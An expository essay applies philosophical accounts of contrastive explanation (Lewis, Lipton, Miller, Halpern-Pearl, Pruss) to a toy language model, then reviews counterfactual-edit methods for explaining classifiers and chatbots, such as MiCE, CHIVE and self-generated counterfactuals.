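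When the explanans is only part of the input, the temperature can change whether the fact or the foil is more probable. Suppose that 40 per cent of inputs with "dog" also contain "stop". Given "dog", "barking" is more probable than "walking" at temperature 1, by 0.51 to 0.42, but "walking" is more probable at temperature 0.2, by 0.55 to 0.45. This is because the model produces "walking" on nearly all of the 60 per cent without "stop" at the low temperature, but still produces "barking" on a fair share of them at temperature 1. A claim in sense 2 about part of an input should therefore state the temperature as well as the distribution.

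### When a provider hides the probabilities

If a provider returns only text, users have to estimate whether p was more probable than q by sending the same prompt many times and counting the outputs. This takes few runs when the probabilities are far apart. On the toy model's full input, a few dozen runs would almost certainly show "barking" ahead of "crying", but it would take about 250 for the expected gap between "walking" and "crying" to reach twice its standard error.

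Rare tokens are harder to compare by counting runs. If a foil has a probability of one in 10,000, it will probably not appear in 1,000 runs, and the count won't distinguish it from a foil a hundred times rarer. Rare facts have the same problem. Someone who sees a strange answer once and never again can conclude that it was unlikely, but can't tell whether it was more likely than another answer that never appeared.

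One advantage of counting is that the user can learn which of two single tokens has the higher logit without knowing the temperature. But the user does need the temperature to calculate the size of the difference. Odds of 7.4 to 1 could come from a logit difference of 2 at temperature 1 or a difference of 1 at temperature 0.5. If the provider adds its own instructions to the prompt, the user knows only part of the input. The counts then describe how the model responds to the user's words combined with those instructions, and may change when the provider rewrites the instructions.

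## Explanations that cite a causal difference

The toy model's full input makes "barking" more probable than "crying", but the word "from" in that input contributes nothing to the difference. Sober excludes such words by requiring an explanation to cite causes as well as meet a condition on probabilities. David Lewis and Peter Lipton rely on causes alone, but they disagree about which causes of the fact explain why it happened rather than the foil. The examples below use greedy decoding unless they mention sampling.

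### Lewis's test

Lewis holds that explaining an event means giving some information about its causal history, which includes its causes, their causes, and so on. The history of a car crash might include an icy road, a bald tyre and a drunk driver, but also the birth of the driver's grandmother. Answering a contrastive question means saying how this history differs from the one the foil would have had.

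Lewis visited Melbourne in 1979, rather than Oxford, Uppsala or Wellington, because Monash University in Melbourne invited him. He says it would have been wrong to answer that he likes places with good friends, good philosophy and plenty of trains. That was a cause of his visit, but it would also have been a cause of a visit to any of the other places. So the test is whether r cites something that was a cause of the fact but would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. If explaining means citing a cause, this is close to Pruss's sense 4.

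On the toy model's full input, "dog" and "stop" are both causes of "barking", because removing either changes the output. The model produces "crying" only when "stop" is present and "dog" is absent. In that case, "stop" is a cause of "crying", because removing it changes the output to "walking". So "dog" passes the test for "barking" rather than "crying", and "stop" correctly fails it.

The result is more doubtful when the foil is "walking". "Stop" passes, because the model never produces "walking" when "stop" is present. But "dog" also passes, because if the model had produced "walking" with "dog" in the input, it would have done so without "dog" too, so the output would not have depended on "dog". Yet removing only "stop" from the full input changes the output from "barking" to "walking". "Dog" is present in both runs, so it can't be what made the difference between them.

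### When the foil has a similar cause of its own

Lipton objects that Lewis's test accepts too much. If Monash and Oxford had both invited Lewis, the Monash invitation would no longer explain why he went to Monash rather than Oxford. But it would still pass the test, because it would have been a cause of his going to Monash and not of his going to Oxford. The problem is worse when fact and foil are compatible. If Smith and Jones both had syphilis, Smith's syphilis doesn't explain why he rather than Jones developed paresis, but it passes because it could not have caused Jones's paresis. Similarly, India's lack of food reserves doesn't explain why there was a famine in India rather than in Egypt if Egypt had no reserves either.

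Applying the test to types of cause, such as invitations in general, does not repair it. An explanation would then have to cite a cause of the fact of a type that would not have caused the foil. If he goes only where he is invited, an invitation would also have been a cause of his going to Oxford, so invitations fail the revised test whether or not Oxford invites him. This is the right result when both universities invite him, but it is wrong when only Monash does, because the invitation is then a good explanation.

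The same problem arises when we compare two runs of a model. Suppose the toy model produces "barking" on the full input and "walking" on an input with "dog" and "from", and we ask why it produced "barking" on the first run rather than on the second. The occurrence of "dog" in the first input helped cause "barking" there, but it could not have caused anything on the second run, which has its own input. That occurrence therefore passes Lewis's test, even though both inputs contain "dog".

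### Lipton's difference condition

Lipton's alternative is the *difference condition*. An explanation of why p rather than q must cite a cause of p that has no corresponding event in the history of not-q. In the question about paresis, the history of not-q is what actually happened to Jones, so Smith's syphilis explains the contrast if Jones had no syphilis, but not if he did. The invitation from Monash explains why Lewis went there rather than to Oxford only if Oxford didn't invite him.

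According to Miller, Lewis considers a hypothetical history in which the foil occurred, whereas Lipton considers the actual history, in which it didn't. None of Pruss's eleven senses includes Lipton's comparison with an actual case.

Lipton points out that his condition resembles John Stuart Mill's *method of difference*, an early account of the controlled experiment. Mill compares a case where an effect occurs with one where it doesn't. If they share every possible cause except one, which is present only where the effect occurs, we may infer that it is a cause. A contrastive explanation also relies on an earlier difference between two cases, but it may cite causes we already know, whereas we use Mill's method to find unknown ones.

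In the two runs above, "dog" fails the difference condition because it is in both inputs, while "stop" meets it because it is only in the first.

### What counts as a corresponding event

Lipton admits that the condition is too simple as it stands, partly because it doesn't specify what counts as "corresponding". Cambridge didn't invite Lewis either, but that doesn't help explain why he went to Monash rather than to Oxford. Lipton says it is usually clear in practice which absence is relevant, but he has no general rule. With models, the correspondence is clear when two prompts match word for word except in one place. It is less clear if one prompt is "Can you stop the dog from" and the other is "Please keep that baby from", because "dog" could correspond to "baby" or to nothing.

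In 1994 Eric Barnes added a requirement that helps with this problem, which is that fact and foil must be possible ends of a single type of causal process. This excludes questions such as why the moon is round rather than Pruss having an odd number of fingers, since no such process could end in either. It also suggests that events correspond when they have the same role in the process, as Monash's and Oxford's invitations do in arranging a visit. Any two tokens in a model's vocabulary meet Barnes's requirement, because the same calculation could have ended in either. It is less clear whether the outputs of two different models meet it. They do if the process is "choosing the next token", but perhaps not if it is "applying these weights".

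Another problem arises when there is no second case to compare. A rise in temperature explains why the mercury in a thermometer rose rather than fell, but there is no other thermometer in which the mercury fell. With a model, researchers can produce the missing case by rerunning it on a changed input.

Lipton also asks whether the absence of a corresponding event is enough, and what to do when there are several differences. The toy model shows why these questions are connected. Suppose it produces "barking" on the full input and "walking" on an input that contains only "from". Both "dog" and "stop" are missing from the second input, and both were causes of "barking" in the first. The next table shows what happens when we make one input more like the other.

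| Starting input | Change | Output |
|---|---|---|
| "dog", "stop", "from" | remove "stop" | walking |
| "dog", "stop", "from" | remove "dog" | crying |
| "from" | add "stop" | crying |
| "from" | add "dog" | walking |
| "from" | add both | barking |

Whether "stop" accounts for the difference by itself depends on which input we start from. Removing only "stop" from the first input produces "walking", but adding only "stop" to the second does not produce "barking". Requiring only that a cited word be absent from the second input is therefore a weak condition, since "dog" and "stop" both meet it and adding either one alone would not have produced "barking".

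Germund Hesslow proposed a stricter test, which Miller describes. A dropped cigarette explains why one barn burned down and others didn't if that barn would not have burned without the cigarette and the others would have burned with one. Oxygen fails the test because the other barns also had oxygen and didn't burn. In the toy example, neither "dog" nor "stop" passes alone, but the two together do. The test may be too strict for causes that seldom produce their effects, such as untreated syphilis. Jones would probably not have developed paresis even if he had had syphilis, so Hesslow would have to reject the standard explanation that Smith rather than Jones developed paresis because only Smith had syphilis.

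### Explaining by what was missing

Lipton's condition, as he worded it, requires a cause that was present in the fact's history. But people often explain events by what didn't happen. *Contrastive Explanation and the Many Absences Problem* (Lavelle, Botterill and Lock, 2012) gives the example of milk that went off because Clover forgot to put it back in the fridge. The Queen didn't put it back either, and the milk would have stayed fresh if she had. The *many absences problem* is to say why Clover's omission explains the sour milk and the Queen's doesn't.

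Lewis accepted that all such absences are causes. In his view, we are alive partly because there is no nerve gas in the air, but this is usually not worth mentioning. Lavelle and colleagues think it better not to count irrelevant absences as explanatory. They extend the difference condition to also allow citing something absent from the fact's history but present in the foil's. If Roger got scurvy on a voyage and his twin Giles didn't, the explanation may be that Roger ate no fresh fruit and Giles did.

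They argue that explanations citing an absence should be as common as those citing a presence. If the presence of some factor explains why p rather than q, then its absence explains why not-q rather than p. Every contrast can therefore be reversed, and half of all causal explanations could cite absences.

The foil then determines which absence matters. When Daisy's houseplant dies, the usual foil is that it goes on living in her care, and the event missing from what actually happened is Daisy watering it. If she had a housekeeper who looked after the plants, the foil would be different, and the explanation might be that he didn't water it. A defender of Lewis could reply that this account relies mostly on context to select the explanation, as Lewis's own view does. The two sides would still disagree about whether "the plant died because the Queen didn't water it" is false or just pointless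 to say.

The many absences problem also arises for language models, because every prompt lacks nearly all the words in the language. Suppose a model completes "Can you stop the baby from" with "crying", and someone asks why it didn't produce "barking". The prompt doesn't contain "dog", "puppy" or "hound", and any of them might have led to "barking". If the questioner is comparing this prompt with "Can you stop the dog from", the answer is the absence of "dog". If she has no second prompt in mind, nothing in the model makes the absence of "dog" a better answer than the absence of "puppy", so whoever answers has to stipulate which one to cite.

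Once somebody has chosen the absence, we can check it with a test Lavelle and colleagues call *difference closure*. We make the fact's history like the foil's and see whether the foil results. If a plant had a fatal fungus, watering it would not have saved it, so the lack of water doesn't explain its death. Testing this usually means finding a similar plant, but we can test a model by editing the prompt and running the model again. On the toy model's input with only "from", the absence of "dog" doesn't by itself explain why the model gives "walking" rather than "barking", because it still gives "walking" when we add "dog".

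When the foil never happened, we also have to decide where its history would have diverged from the actual one. Clover says she would have put the milk away if an exciting phone call hadn't distracted her. Lavelle and colleagues accept both her failure to put the milk away and the call as explanations, and suggest that the call may be the better one. Similarly, a prompt may lack "dog" because a program cut off the start of a long conversation. An engineer might prefer to explain the output by the cut, although the model's calculation depends only on the words that reached it.

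### Structural causal models

Miller uses *structural causal models* to turn the difference condition into something a program could check. In such a model, exogenous variables get their values from outside the model, and each endogenous variable has an equation that calculates its value from other variables. An *intervention* replaces one variable's equation with a fixed value and leaves the other equations unchanged. In most sciences, researchers have to infer the equations from evidence, but the code and weights of a trained model already supply them. For the toy model, the endogenous variables can be d, s, f and the output. The user's decisions about which words to type are exogenous, and setting d to 0 is an intervention.

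Joseph Halpern and Judea Pearl used these models to define an *actual cause*. In Halpern's later version, a set of values is an actual cause of an event under three conditions:

1. The variables really had those values, and the event really happened.
2. Changing those values would have prevented the event, perhaps while holding some other variables at their actual values.
3. No smaller part of the set meets the first two conditions.

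The clause about holding other variables fixed handles backup causes. Suppose Suzy and Billy both throw stones at a bottle, and Suzy's stone arrives first and breaks it. Without her throw, Billy's stone would have broken it. But his stone didn't hit the bottle, and if we hold that fixed, the bottle survives without Suzy's throw, so her throw was a cause.

On the toy model's full input, d = 1 and s = 1 are each an actual cause of "barking", but f = 1 is not an actual cause if the only variables are the words and the output.

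### Miller's contrastive causes

Miller defines a *contrastive cause* as a pair of settings for the same variables, one actual and one alternative. For a question about a single case, the pair must meet five conditions:

1. The actual values are all or part of an actual cause of the fact.
2. The foil did not happen.
3. In some situation that interventions could bring about, the alternative values are all or part of an actual cause of the foil.
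4. Each variable has a different value in the two settings.
5. No further variable could be added without breaking one of the first four conditions.

The fourth condition is Lipton's idea of a difference. The third condition replaces Lipton's second case with a hypothetical one, so the definition applies even when nobody has observed the foil. Miller's requirement that the foil be possible also comes from this condition.

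Suppose the toy model produces "barking" on the full input and the foil is "crying". The candidates are d = 1 and s = 1, the two causes of "barking". The model can produce "crying" only when d = 0 and s = 1, and d = 0 is then a cause of "crying", so the pair "d = 1 rather than 0" meets the conditions. Since s is 1 in both cases, it is not part of the contrastive cause. Now suppose the foil is "walking". The model produces "walking" whenever "stop" is absent, whatever the value of d, so s = 0 is a cause of "walking" and d = 0 is not. The contrastive cause is therefore "s = 1 rather than 0". Miller's definition thus excludes "dog" as an explanation of "barking" rather than "walking", although "dog" passed Lewis's test.

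Miller's example is a program that identifies insects and spiders from a table of features. Bees and flies both have six legs and five eyes, but in his table a bee has a stinger and four wings, while a fly has no stinger and two wings. The program classified a picture as a bee rather than a fly because the picture showed a stinger rather than none and four wings rather than two. Miller thinks that the number of wings would be a satisfactory answer on its own. But the program outputs "unknown" for any combination that isn't in its table, so changing only the number of wings to two would give "unknown". To get "fly", we have to remove the stinger as well.

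Miller states as a theorem that if we collect all the contrastive causes and give the variables their alternative values, the foil occurs and the fact doesn't. This holds for the toy model's full input, since setting d to 0 gives "crying" and setting s to 0 gives "walking". It fails when the input is only "from", which gives "walking", and the foil is "barking". The absence of "stop" was a cause of "walking", but the absence of "dog" wasn't, because adding "dog" alone changes nothing. The only contrastive cause among the words is therefore "s = 0 rather than 1", and setting s to 1 gives "crying", not "barking". The proof assumes that any further change needed to get the foil must also be a contrastive cause, without checking that the actual value helped cause the fact. (The theorem is trivially true if we count the output as a cause of itself, but Miller's examples don't do this.) So even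 when a contrastive cause meets all five conditions, it is worth running the changed input to check that it gives the foil.

### What the questioner already knows

Miller distinguishes a contrastive cause from a *contrastive explanation*, which also depends on what the questioner knows. He represents her knowledge as the set of situations that she thinks possible, and requires the following:

1. In all of these situations, the fact happened and the foil didn't.
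2. The pair is a contrastive cause in every one of them where the variables have the cited values. (Miller uses a looser notion of cause here, without the requirement that it be minimal.)
3. No smaller pair would do.
4. She doesn't already know that the cited values are the actual ones, or that the alternative values would hold in the foil's case.

Surprisingly, the last condition can rule out citing "dog" to explain the toy model's output. A questioner who knows the model's equations and knows that it produced "barking" can work out that the input contained both "dog" and "stop", so citing "dog" would tell her nothing new. Miller accepts a similar result in an example about a planning program, reasoning that someone who can infer the answer doesn't need an explanation.

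People who ask about real models can usually see the prompt but don't know how the model works. Miller's more general definition covers their case by letting an explanation include a statement about the model's equations. For the toy model, such a statement might be that "barking" has a higher logit than "crying" exactly when "dog" is present. This is harder to verify than a claim about one input because it covers every input.

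### The match that was never dropped

*Modifications of the Miller definition of contrastive (counterfactual) explanations* (McAreavey and Liu, 2023) shows that Miller's definition can give absurd answers. Miller's definition builds on an early definition of explanation by Halpern and Pearl, which Halpern has since replaced.

In one of their examples, a forest burns if lightning strikes, or if someone drops a match where benzine, a flammable liquid, has spilled. The questioner knows that lightning struck. She doesn't know whether anyone dropped a match, but knows that if anyone did, there was benzine. She asks why there was a fire rather than no fire. One answer that Miller's definition allows is that there was no match rather than a match.

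The trouble comes from the early definition, which requires an explanation to contain an actual cause in every situation where the explanation holds. Lightning alone fails this requirement because, in a situation with lightning, a match and benzine, the forest would have burned without the lightning. "Lightning and no match" meets it because, without a match, the fire did depend on the lightning. The contrastive definition then selects the irrelevant part of this explanation.

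McAreavey and Liu repair the definition in two ways. The first uses Halpern's later account, which requires an explanation to include at least part of an actual cause and to be enough to produce the fact in every situation the questioner thinks possible. The second uses Jan Borner's account, which requires the explanation, together with things the questioner is already sure of, to be enough to produce the fact in any situation at all. Both versions reject "no match rather than match" and accept "lightning rather than no lightning". They also accept "fire rather than no fire", in which the fire explains itself, so they still need something like Pruss's rule that an explanation can't contain what it explains.

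Halpern's account accepts the match, but not the benzine, as an explanation of the fire, because the questioner could deduce the benzine from the match. Borner complains that this leaves people with riddles to solve, and his account allows an explanation that mentions both the match and the benzine. In the contrastive version, each counts as a possible explanation on its own.

McAreavey and Liu also prove that all three definitions have the same structure if fact and foil are incompatible, a condition Miller assumed but did not state in his theorem. Each definition takes part of an explanation of the fact and part of an explanation of the foil in an altered model, and keeps the variables on which the two parts differ. Such a definition is therefore only as good as the account of ordinary explanation it starts from, as is also true of Pruss's senses.

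The result is relevant to a method for explaining classifiers that finds a changed input that would have produced a different output. McAreavey and Liu cite surveys that found more than 350 papers on this method. They say it fits easily into structural causal models, but that it is unclear to what extent these changed inputs count as explanations. In the toy model, the smallest changes that lead to "crying" and to "walking" involve the same words as Miller's contrastive causes.

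### Reruns and the choice of variables

We can compute exactly whether several of these conditions hold for a given prompt. We can see whether the input contains "dog" and which token the model produced. Rerunning the model without "dog" shows whether the output depended on it, and rerunning it with the foil's value shows whether the foil results. A single run that produces the foil proves that the foil is possible.

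Showing that something is *not* part of a contrastive cause is harder, because the claim covers every situation that interventions could produce. The toy model's table lists them all, but a 100-word prompt has about 10³⁰ subsets of words that could be deleted. Researchers can test some of these and estimate the rest, or use a proof when one is available.

Other conditions depend on how we divide the model into variables, and we can't determine how to divide it by rerunning it. Lewis remarks that there is "no one right way" of dividing up a causal history. A tyre's baldness, for example, consists of the baldness of its inner half and that of its outer half. If we treat the phrase "stop the dog" as one variable, either present or absent, then removing it from the toy model's full input gives "walking". No setting of the variables gives "crying" any more, so that foil has no contrastive cause.

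Dividing a model into more variables can turn an irrelevant word into a cause. Suppose we add the three logits to the toy model's list of variables. Halpern's definition lets us hold the logit of "walking" at its actual value, 4.5, while we remove "from". The logit of "barking" then falls from 6 to 4, and the output becomes "walking". So "from" is now an actual cause of "barking" and part of a contrastive cause of "barking" rather than "walking". No ordinary prompt could produce this combination of logits, but a researcher could produce it by overwriting one of them during a run. Someone who wants to know how the choice of words affects the output can therefore ignore "from", while someone studying the internal calculation may have reason to mention it.

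A causal explanation also depends on the values each variable can take, since deleting "dog" from the prompt may give a different output from replacing it with "baby". The explanation should therefore state both the variables and the alternatives, as in "because the prompt contained 'dog' rather than 'baby'".

When the model samples its output, the random draw becomes another exogenous variable, and we need an equation that turns the draw and the probabilities into a token. In the earlier example with a draw of 0.3, removing "stop" changed the output under one ordering of the tokens but not under the reverse. Each ordering gives a different equation, so whether "stop" is an actual cause of that sampled output depends on which equation we use.

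## Explanations that would not have served for the foil

Lipton and Miller look for something that differs between the fact and the foil. Pruss's senses 3 to 7 instead exclude explanations that would have worked just as well if the foil had happened. As noted earlier, this rules out "from", which would have explained "crying" as well as "barking".

Wesley Salmon discussed a general principle of this kind, that if circumstances of one type correctly explain an event, then circumstances of that type can't correctly explain an incompatible event on another occasion. He rejected the principle because he thought chance events have explanations. For example, sampling from the toy model on its full input gives "barking" on most runs and "crying" on about one in ten. If the input explains the output every time, the same circumstances explain incompatible outputs.

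Pruss isn't sure whether the principle is true, but he argues that chance events can have explanations that satisfy it. He also suggests that it might apply only to contrastive explanations.

### The wristwatch

In a 2012 post, Pruss gives a strict and a weak version of the requirement. The strict version (sense 3) requires that it be impossible for r to explain q. The weak version (sense 4) requires only that r would not have explained q if q had happened.

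He tests the strict version on a woman who wears her watch on her right wrist rather than her left because, she says, she didn't want to be like everyone else. This seems a good answer, but it fails the strict version because, in a country where most people wear watches on the right, it would explain why she wore hers on the left.

Even if her full answer includes the fact that everyone else wears a watch on the left, it could still explain a watch on her left wrist if it were Lent and she lived in a community where people try to frustrate their own minor preferences. If we add that she had no reason to frustrate her preferences, Pruss imagines aliens who frustrate people's preferences in exactly that situation. We can exclude the aliens too, but he doubts that the additions ever end. The weak version avoids the problem because it considers only what would have happened if she had worn the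 watch on her left wrist, and in that case there would still have been no aliens.

"The input contains 'dog'" has the same difficulty. It explains why the toy model produced "barking" rather than "crying", but in a model with different coefficients, "dog" might lead to "crying". With a program, though, we can add enough conditions to remove the difficulty. If we add the coefficients and the greedy decoding rule, the explanation rules out "crying" and so can't explain it. A computer fault could still play the role of the aliens, but we can exclude it by requiring that the program run correctly.

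### The electron

Sense 6 is stricter than sense 4 because it also depends on what else the grounds of r could explain. One of Pruss's examples from physics shows the difference. An electron's spin can be in a combination of "up" and "down", each with a number called an *amplitude*. The squared size of each amplitude is the probability that a measurement finds that direction. Here the amplitudes are 3/5 for up and 4/5 for down, so the probabilities are 9/25 and 16/25. The measurement finds up, the less likely result.

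The exact state explains this result, if chance events have explanations, but it would have explained a result of down at least as well. Pruss therefore offers a weaker statement, as he did for the loaded coin, that the probability of up was *at least* 9/25. He argues that the rest of the information is irrelevant to why the result was up, and points out that Salmon himself thought irrelevant information ruins an explanation. The weaker statement can't explain why a measurement found down, so it meets conditions 3 and 4.

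The statement fails condition 6. The electron's exact state makes it true, but also makes it true that the probability of down was at least 16/25, which would have explained a result of down. The first statement also fails condition 7 if we measure how well a statement explains a result by the probability it gives that result, a measure Salmon would reject. By that measure, an explanation of down could meet condition 7, because the probability of up was only 9/25.

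Pruss (2011), in *Contrastive explanations of free choices*, had already used "at least" in this way for decisions. If someone chose A rather than B, the explanation is that her reasons favoured A with at least a certain strength and B with at most a certain strength. If she had chosen B, "at least" would have applied to B and "at most" to A. Pruss presents this as weaker than a more common requirement that r settle which option happened, given that one of them did. He requires only that r could explain just one of them.

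This makes conditions 3 and 4 easy to meet. Whatever the strengths of her reasons, there is a true statement of this form for either choice. The omitted information may also be relevant. The electron's two probabilities add up to 1, so "up was at least 9/25" already implies "down was at most 16/25". The statement leaves out only that up was no more likely than 9/25, which is unfavourable to the explanation. Anyone who thinks an explanation shouldn't omit unfavourable facts has a reason to prefer conditions 6 and 7.

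Pruss thinks that quantum events could meet even these conditions, given a suitable metaphysical theory. For example, the electron might have separate tendencies towards up and towards down, so that statements about the two have different grounds. A language model similarly calculates a separate logit for each token. "The logit of 'barking' was at least 6" has narrower grounds than a statement about the probability of "barking", which depends on all three logits. But the same logit also makes it true that "barking" had a logit of *at most* 6, which left "crying" some chance. Whether that would have helped explain "crying" depends on what we mean by explaining.

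### What would have been different earlier

Conditions 4 to 7 are hard to test because we need to know how things would have differed *before* q if q had happened instead. Lipton calls claims of this kind backward counterfactuals. We can be fairly sure that a match would not have lit if nobody had struck it, but it is harder to say whether somebody would still have struck it if it had not lit.

Lewis usually held that if the present had been different, the past would have been the same until a small "miracle", a break in the actual laws of nature, produced the difference. Lipton objects that this view implies the laws of nature would have been different if you had not read his article. He adds that Lewis's own test for contrastive explanations needs the past to change. If Lewis had gone to Oxford rather than Monash, he would have written different letters and booked different tickets. If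 everything had been the same until a miracle put him in Oxford, nobody could say that his wish to see friends would have been a cause of his going there but the invitation from Monash would not have been.

Lipton prefers to hold the laws fixed and ask how the past would have differed. The question is then vague, and he thinks a specific foil reduces the vagueness in two ways:

- It *focusses* the alternative. Johnson could have lost the race in many ways, but if we stipulate that he lost to Christie, it is easier to say what would have been different.
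- It *fixes* shared history. If we ask why Smith rather than Jones developed paresis, we hold fixed every part of Smith's past that resembles Jones's, including similarities we don't know about.

Because the fact and the foil share so many conditions, the remaining difference is nearly sufficient for the fact. Lipton calls this "sufficiency on the cheap", since the explanation doesn't have to state all the shared conditions, as a full deduction would.

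Both approaches can be applied to the toy model under greedy decoding. Following Lewis, we would keep the input and the coefficients and suppose that the program output "crying" although "barking" had the higher logit. No word in the input would explain that output, so every word would meet condition 4. Following Lipton, we keep the program and suppose that the input was different. If we ask only why the output was "barking", the input might have lacked either "dog" or "stop". Once we name "crying" as the foil, we know that the input lacked "dog".

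When the model samples its output, another random draw could have produced "crying" without a miracle or a different input, so we can apply condition 4 to the original input. If explaining an output means raising its logit, "stop" fails the condition because it adds 1 to the logit of "crying", and "dog" meets it because it adds nothing.

### The nearest input that gives the foil

Lipton's approach suggests a way to test condition 4 under greedy decoding:

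1. Keep the model fixed and find the smallest edit to the input that makes it produce the foil.
2. Check whether r is still true of the edited input. If it isn't, r can't explain the foil there, and the condition is met.
3. If r is still true, decide whether it explains the foil on the edited input. If it does, the condition fails.

For "barking" rather than "crying", the smallest edit to the toy model's full input removes "dog". As with Lewis's test, "dog" meets the condition and "stop" does not.

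The smallest edit that changes the output from "barking" to "walking" removes "stop", so "stop" meets the condition. "Dog" remains in the edited input, where it favours "walking" but isn't needed for the model to output it. Whether "dog" explains "walking" there depends on the account of explanation. The table compares four such accounts.

| "Dog" explains an output if it | For "barking" on the full input | For "walking" on the edited input | Condition 4 | Condition 5 |
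|---|---|---|---|---|
| raises the output's logit | yes, by 3 | yes, by 2 | fails | met |
| raises the output's probability | yes, from 0.231 to 0.736 | yes, from 0.547 to 0.592 | fails | met |
| improves the output's margin over its closest rival | yes, from −1 to 1.5 | no, it is 0.5 either way | met | met |
| is needed for greedy decoding to choose the output | yes | no | met | met |

All the numbers are computed, but the accounts differ on whether condition 4 is met. Condition 5 requires only that "dog" explain "barking" better than it would have explained "walking", and this is met on every account. For a statement about which words are present, conditions 6 and 7 are unlikely to give different results from 4 and 5, because the grounds are the presence of the word.

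Step 1 has to find the smallest edit, because unnecessary changes make the test too easy to pass. Removing both "dog" and "from" also makes the toy model produce "crying". If we used that edit, "the input contains 'from'" would be false of the edited input, so "from" would wrongly meet the condition.

### Editing real text

For a real model, the hard part is finding the edit. *Explaining NLP Models via Minimal Contrastive Editing (MICE)* (Ross, Marasović and Peters, 2020) presents an early method, MiCE. It explains a text classifier using a second model, the editor, which fills in gaps in a text.

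In the first stage, MiCE measures how sensitive the classifier's logit for a label is to small changes in the numbers that represent each word. It then hides the 20 to 55 per cent of words to which the logit is most sensitive and trains the editor to restore them from the remaining text and the label, so that the editor learns which words go with which label.

In the second stage, MiCE produces the edits by hiding some of the most sensitive words, putting the foil's label in front of the text, and having the editor propose 15 ways of filling the gaps. It varies the share of hidden words to find a small share that is enough to change the classifier's output. It keeps the three candidates that give the foil the highest probability, and continues until the classifier outputs the foil or three rounds have passed.

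Ross and colleagues used the label with the second-highest probability as the foil and tested three tasks. The size of an edit is the number of words inserted, deleted or replaced, as a share of the original text.

| Task | Edits that produced the foil | Average size of edit |
|---|---|---|
| Film reviews, positive or negative | 100% | 17.3% |
| Newsgroup posts, six topics | 99.2% | 26.1% |
| Multiple-choice questions about a passage | 91.5% | 33.1% |

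The first stage mainly reduced the size of the edits. Without it, the edits to film reviews still worked 99.5 per cent of the time but changed 36 per cent of the text.

In one example, the classifier predicted that Ann would travel "by train" rather than "on foot", and the edit replaced a reference to meeting her at the train station. In another, the classifier labelled an enthusiastic review negative after MiCE changed its rating from 7/10 to 4/10. The rating therefore meets condition 4 as an explanation of why the classifier labelled the original review positive rather than negative. Ross and colleagues then examined 902 edits that each changed at most 5 per cent of a review. Ratings were among the items MiCE removed or inserted most often relative to how common they were, which suggests that the classifier generally relied on them.

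These edits aren't strictly minimal. Ross and colleagues acknowledge that part of an edit might have been enough to produce the foil, and that checking this would take too much computation. A single edit to a film review already took about 15 seconds. Solvers can find sets of changes and prove them minimal, but only for much smaller problems.

### More than one nearest edit

Ross and colleagues also compared MiCE's edits with people's edits on 76 film reviews. MiCE's edits amounted to 17.9 per cent of the text and people's to 14.9 per cent, and both kinds changed the classifier's output. But MiCE changed only about 30 per cent of the original words that people had changed. So a review can have at least two quite different edits of similar size that lead to the foil.

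The choice of edit can change the result of the test. Suppose the toy model has another input word, "baby", which adds 3 to the logit of "crying" and nothing to the others. We can turn "barking" into "crying" either by deleting "dog" or by inserting "baby" (as in "Can you stop the dog and baby from"), which raises the logit of "crying" to 7. After the deletion, the model produces "crying" only if "stop" is present. After the insertion, it produces "crying" even without "stop", because the logits are then 5, 6 and 5.5, and "crying" still has the highest. If explaining an output means being needed for it, "stop" fails condition 4 with the first edit and meets it with the second.

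Which edit is smaller depends on how we measure distance. Counting changed words gives a tie. Counting changed letters favours deleting "dog", while a measure of similarity in meaning might favour keeping the dog in the sentence. The model doesn't determine which measure is right, so we have to choose one.

The same is true of numerical inputs. Suppose that the toy model's inputs could take any value from 0 to 1, and that the foil is "walking". If distance is the total change, the nearest edit lowers only s, by just over 0.75. If distance is measured in a straight line, the nearest edit lowers s by just over 0.6 and also lowers d, the input for "dog", by just over 0.3.

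A small edit may also be useless to the person who asked, such as one that makes a loan applicant ten years younger. *Counterfactual Training* (2026) takes the unusual approach of changing the model instead of the search for edits. It describes a way to train models so that the edits that change their outputs are more realistic and respect limits on which features a person can alter.

### Testing edits on chatbots

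MiCE works with classifiers that choose from a few labels. Karvonen, Ong and colleagues (2026), in *Would this change your answer?*, search for edits that change the behaviour of general language models. Their system, CHIVE, samples 30 responses to each of tens of thousands of prompts, many from real conversations. Another language model picks a surprising behaviour, then tries 5 to 15 edits to the prompt and measures how often the behaviour occurs after each. A separate judge scores how well the results support the proposed explanation. A complete investigation costs about one or two dollars.

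When explaining a script, the language model Gemma-3-27B wrote that randomNum(10, 2) returns numbers from 2 to 9, although the code returns 2 to 11. The function's two parameters were named "max" and "min". The mistake appeared in 26 of 30 responses, but in only 1 of 30 when the system renamed the parameters "a" and "b", which doesn't affect what the code does. The names "upper" and "lower" also caused the mistake, but "multiplier" and "offset" didn't. So the mistake is better explained by the names suggesting a range than by the particular words "max" and "min".

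This is good evidence that the names made a difference, but CHIVE searches for informative edits, not the smallest ones. Karvonen and colleagues treat only the measured effects of the edits as reliable, since many of the written explanations probably miss other causes. They also gave a language model three tools that describe another model's internal states, but none improved its predictions of which edits would change that model's behaviour. The descriptions often included both the edited feature and the behaviour, but hardly ever a causal link between them.

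### Asking the model for the edit

A method that takes less work is to ask the model how the input would have to change for it to give a different answer. Researchers call the reply a *self-generated counterfactual explanation*. We can check whether the suggested edit changes the answer by giving the model the edited input in a new conversation.

Dehghanighobadi, Fischer and Zafar (2025), in *Can LLMs Explain Themselves Counterfactually?*, ran this check on seven models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. Depending on the model, 42 to 99 per cent of the edits produced the intended answer on film reviews, and 0 to 13 per cent did on school mathematics problems.

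A Llama model with 70 billion parameters correctly solved one of these problems, which asks for the weight of a box and has the answer 16 pounds. When asked to revise the problem so that the answer would be 25, the model changed a starting weight of 2 pounds to 3. The correct answer to the revised problem is 22, but the model answered 26.

The results were very different when the earlier conversation stayed in the model's context. One Mistral model went from 0 to 86 per cent on the mathematics problems. The conversation contained the target answer, so the model may have repeated it. A check in the same conversation is therefore poor evidence of how the model would have answered the edited problem without that conversation.

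The experiment couldn't show whether a smaller edit would have worked. On a set of yes-or-no decisions about people, 84 per cent of each of the three models' edits produced the intended answer, but the average edit changed 14 per cent of the text for one model, 23 per cent for another and 30 per cent for the third.

Mayne, Kearns and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Don't Know Their Own Decision Boundaries*, solved this problem by using inputs simple enough to enumerate. In one task, the model predicts from a person's age and education whether they earn more than $50,000. There are 1,920 possible combinations, so the researchers asked the model about all of them and found the nearest one that gave the other answer. The other two tasks had four features each, with 1,600 combinations for house prices and 1,936 for heart disease. They measured nearness with Gower's distance, which puts the features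 on a common scale so that differences in age and education, for example, can be combined.

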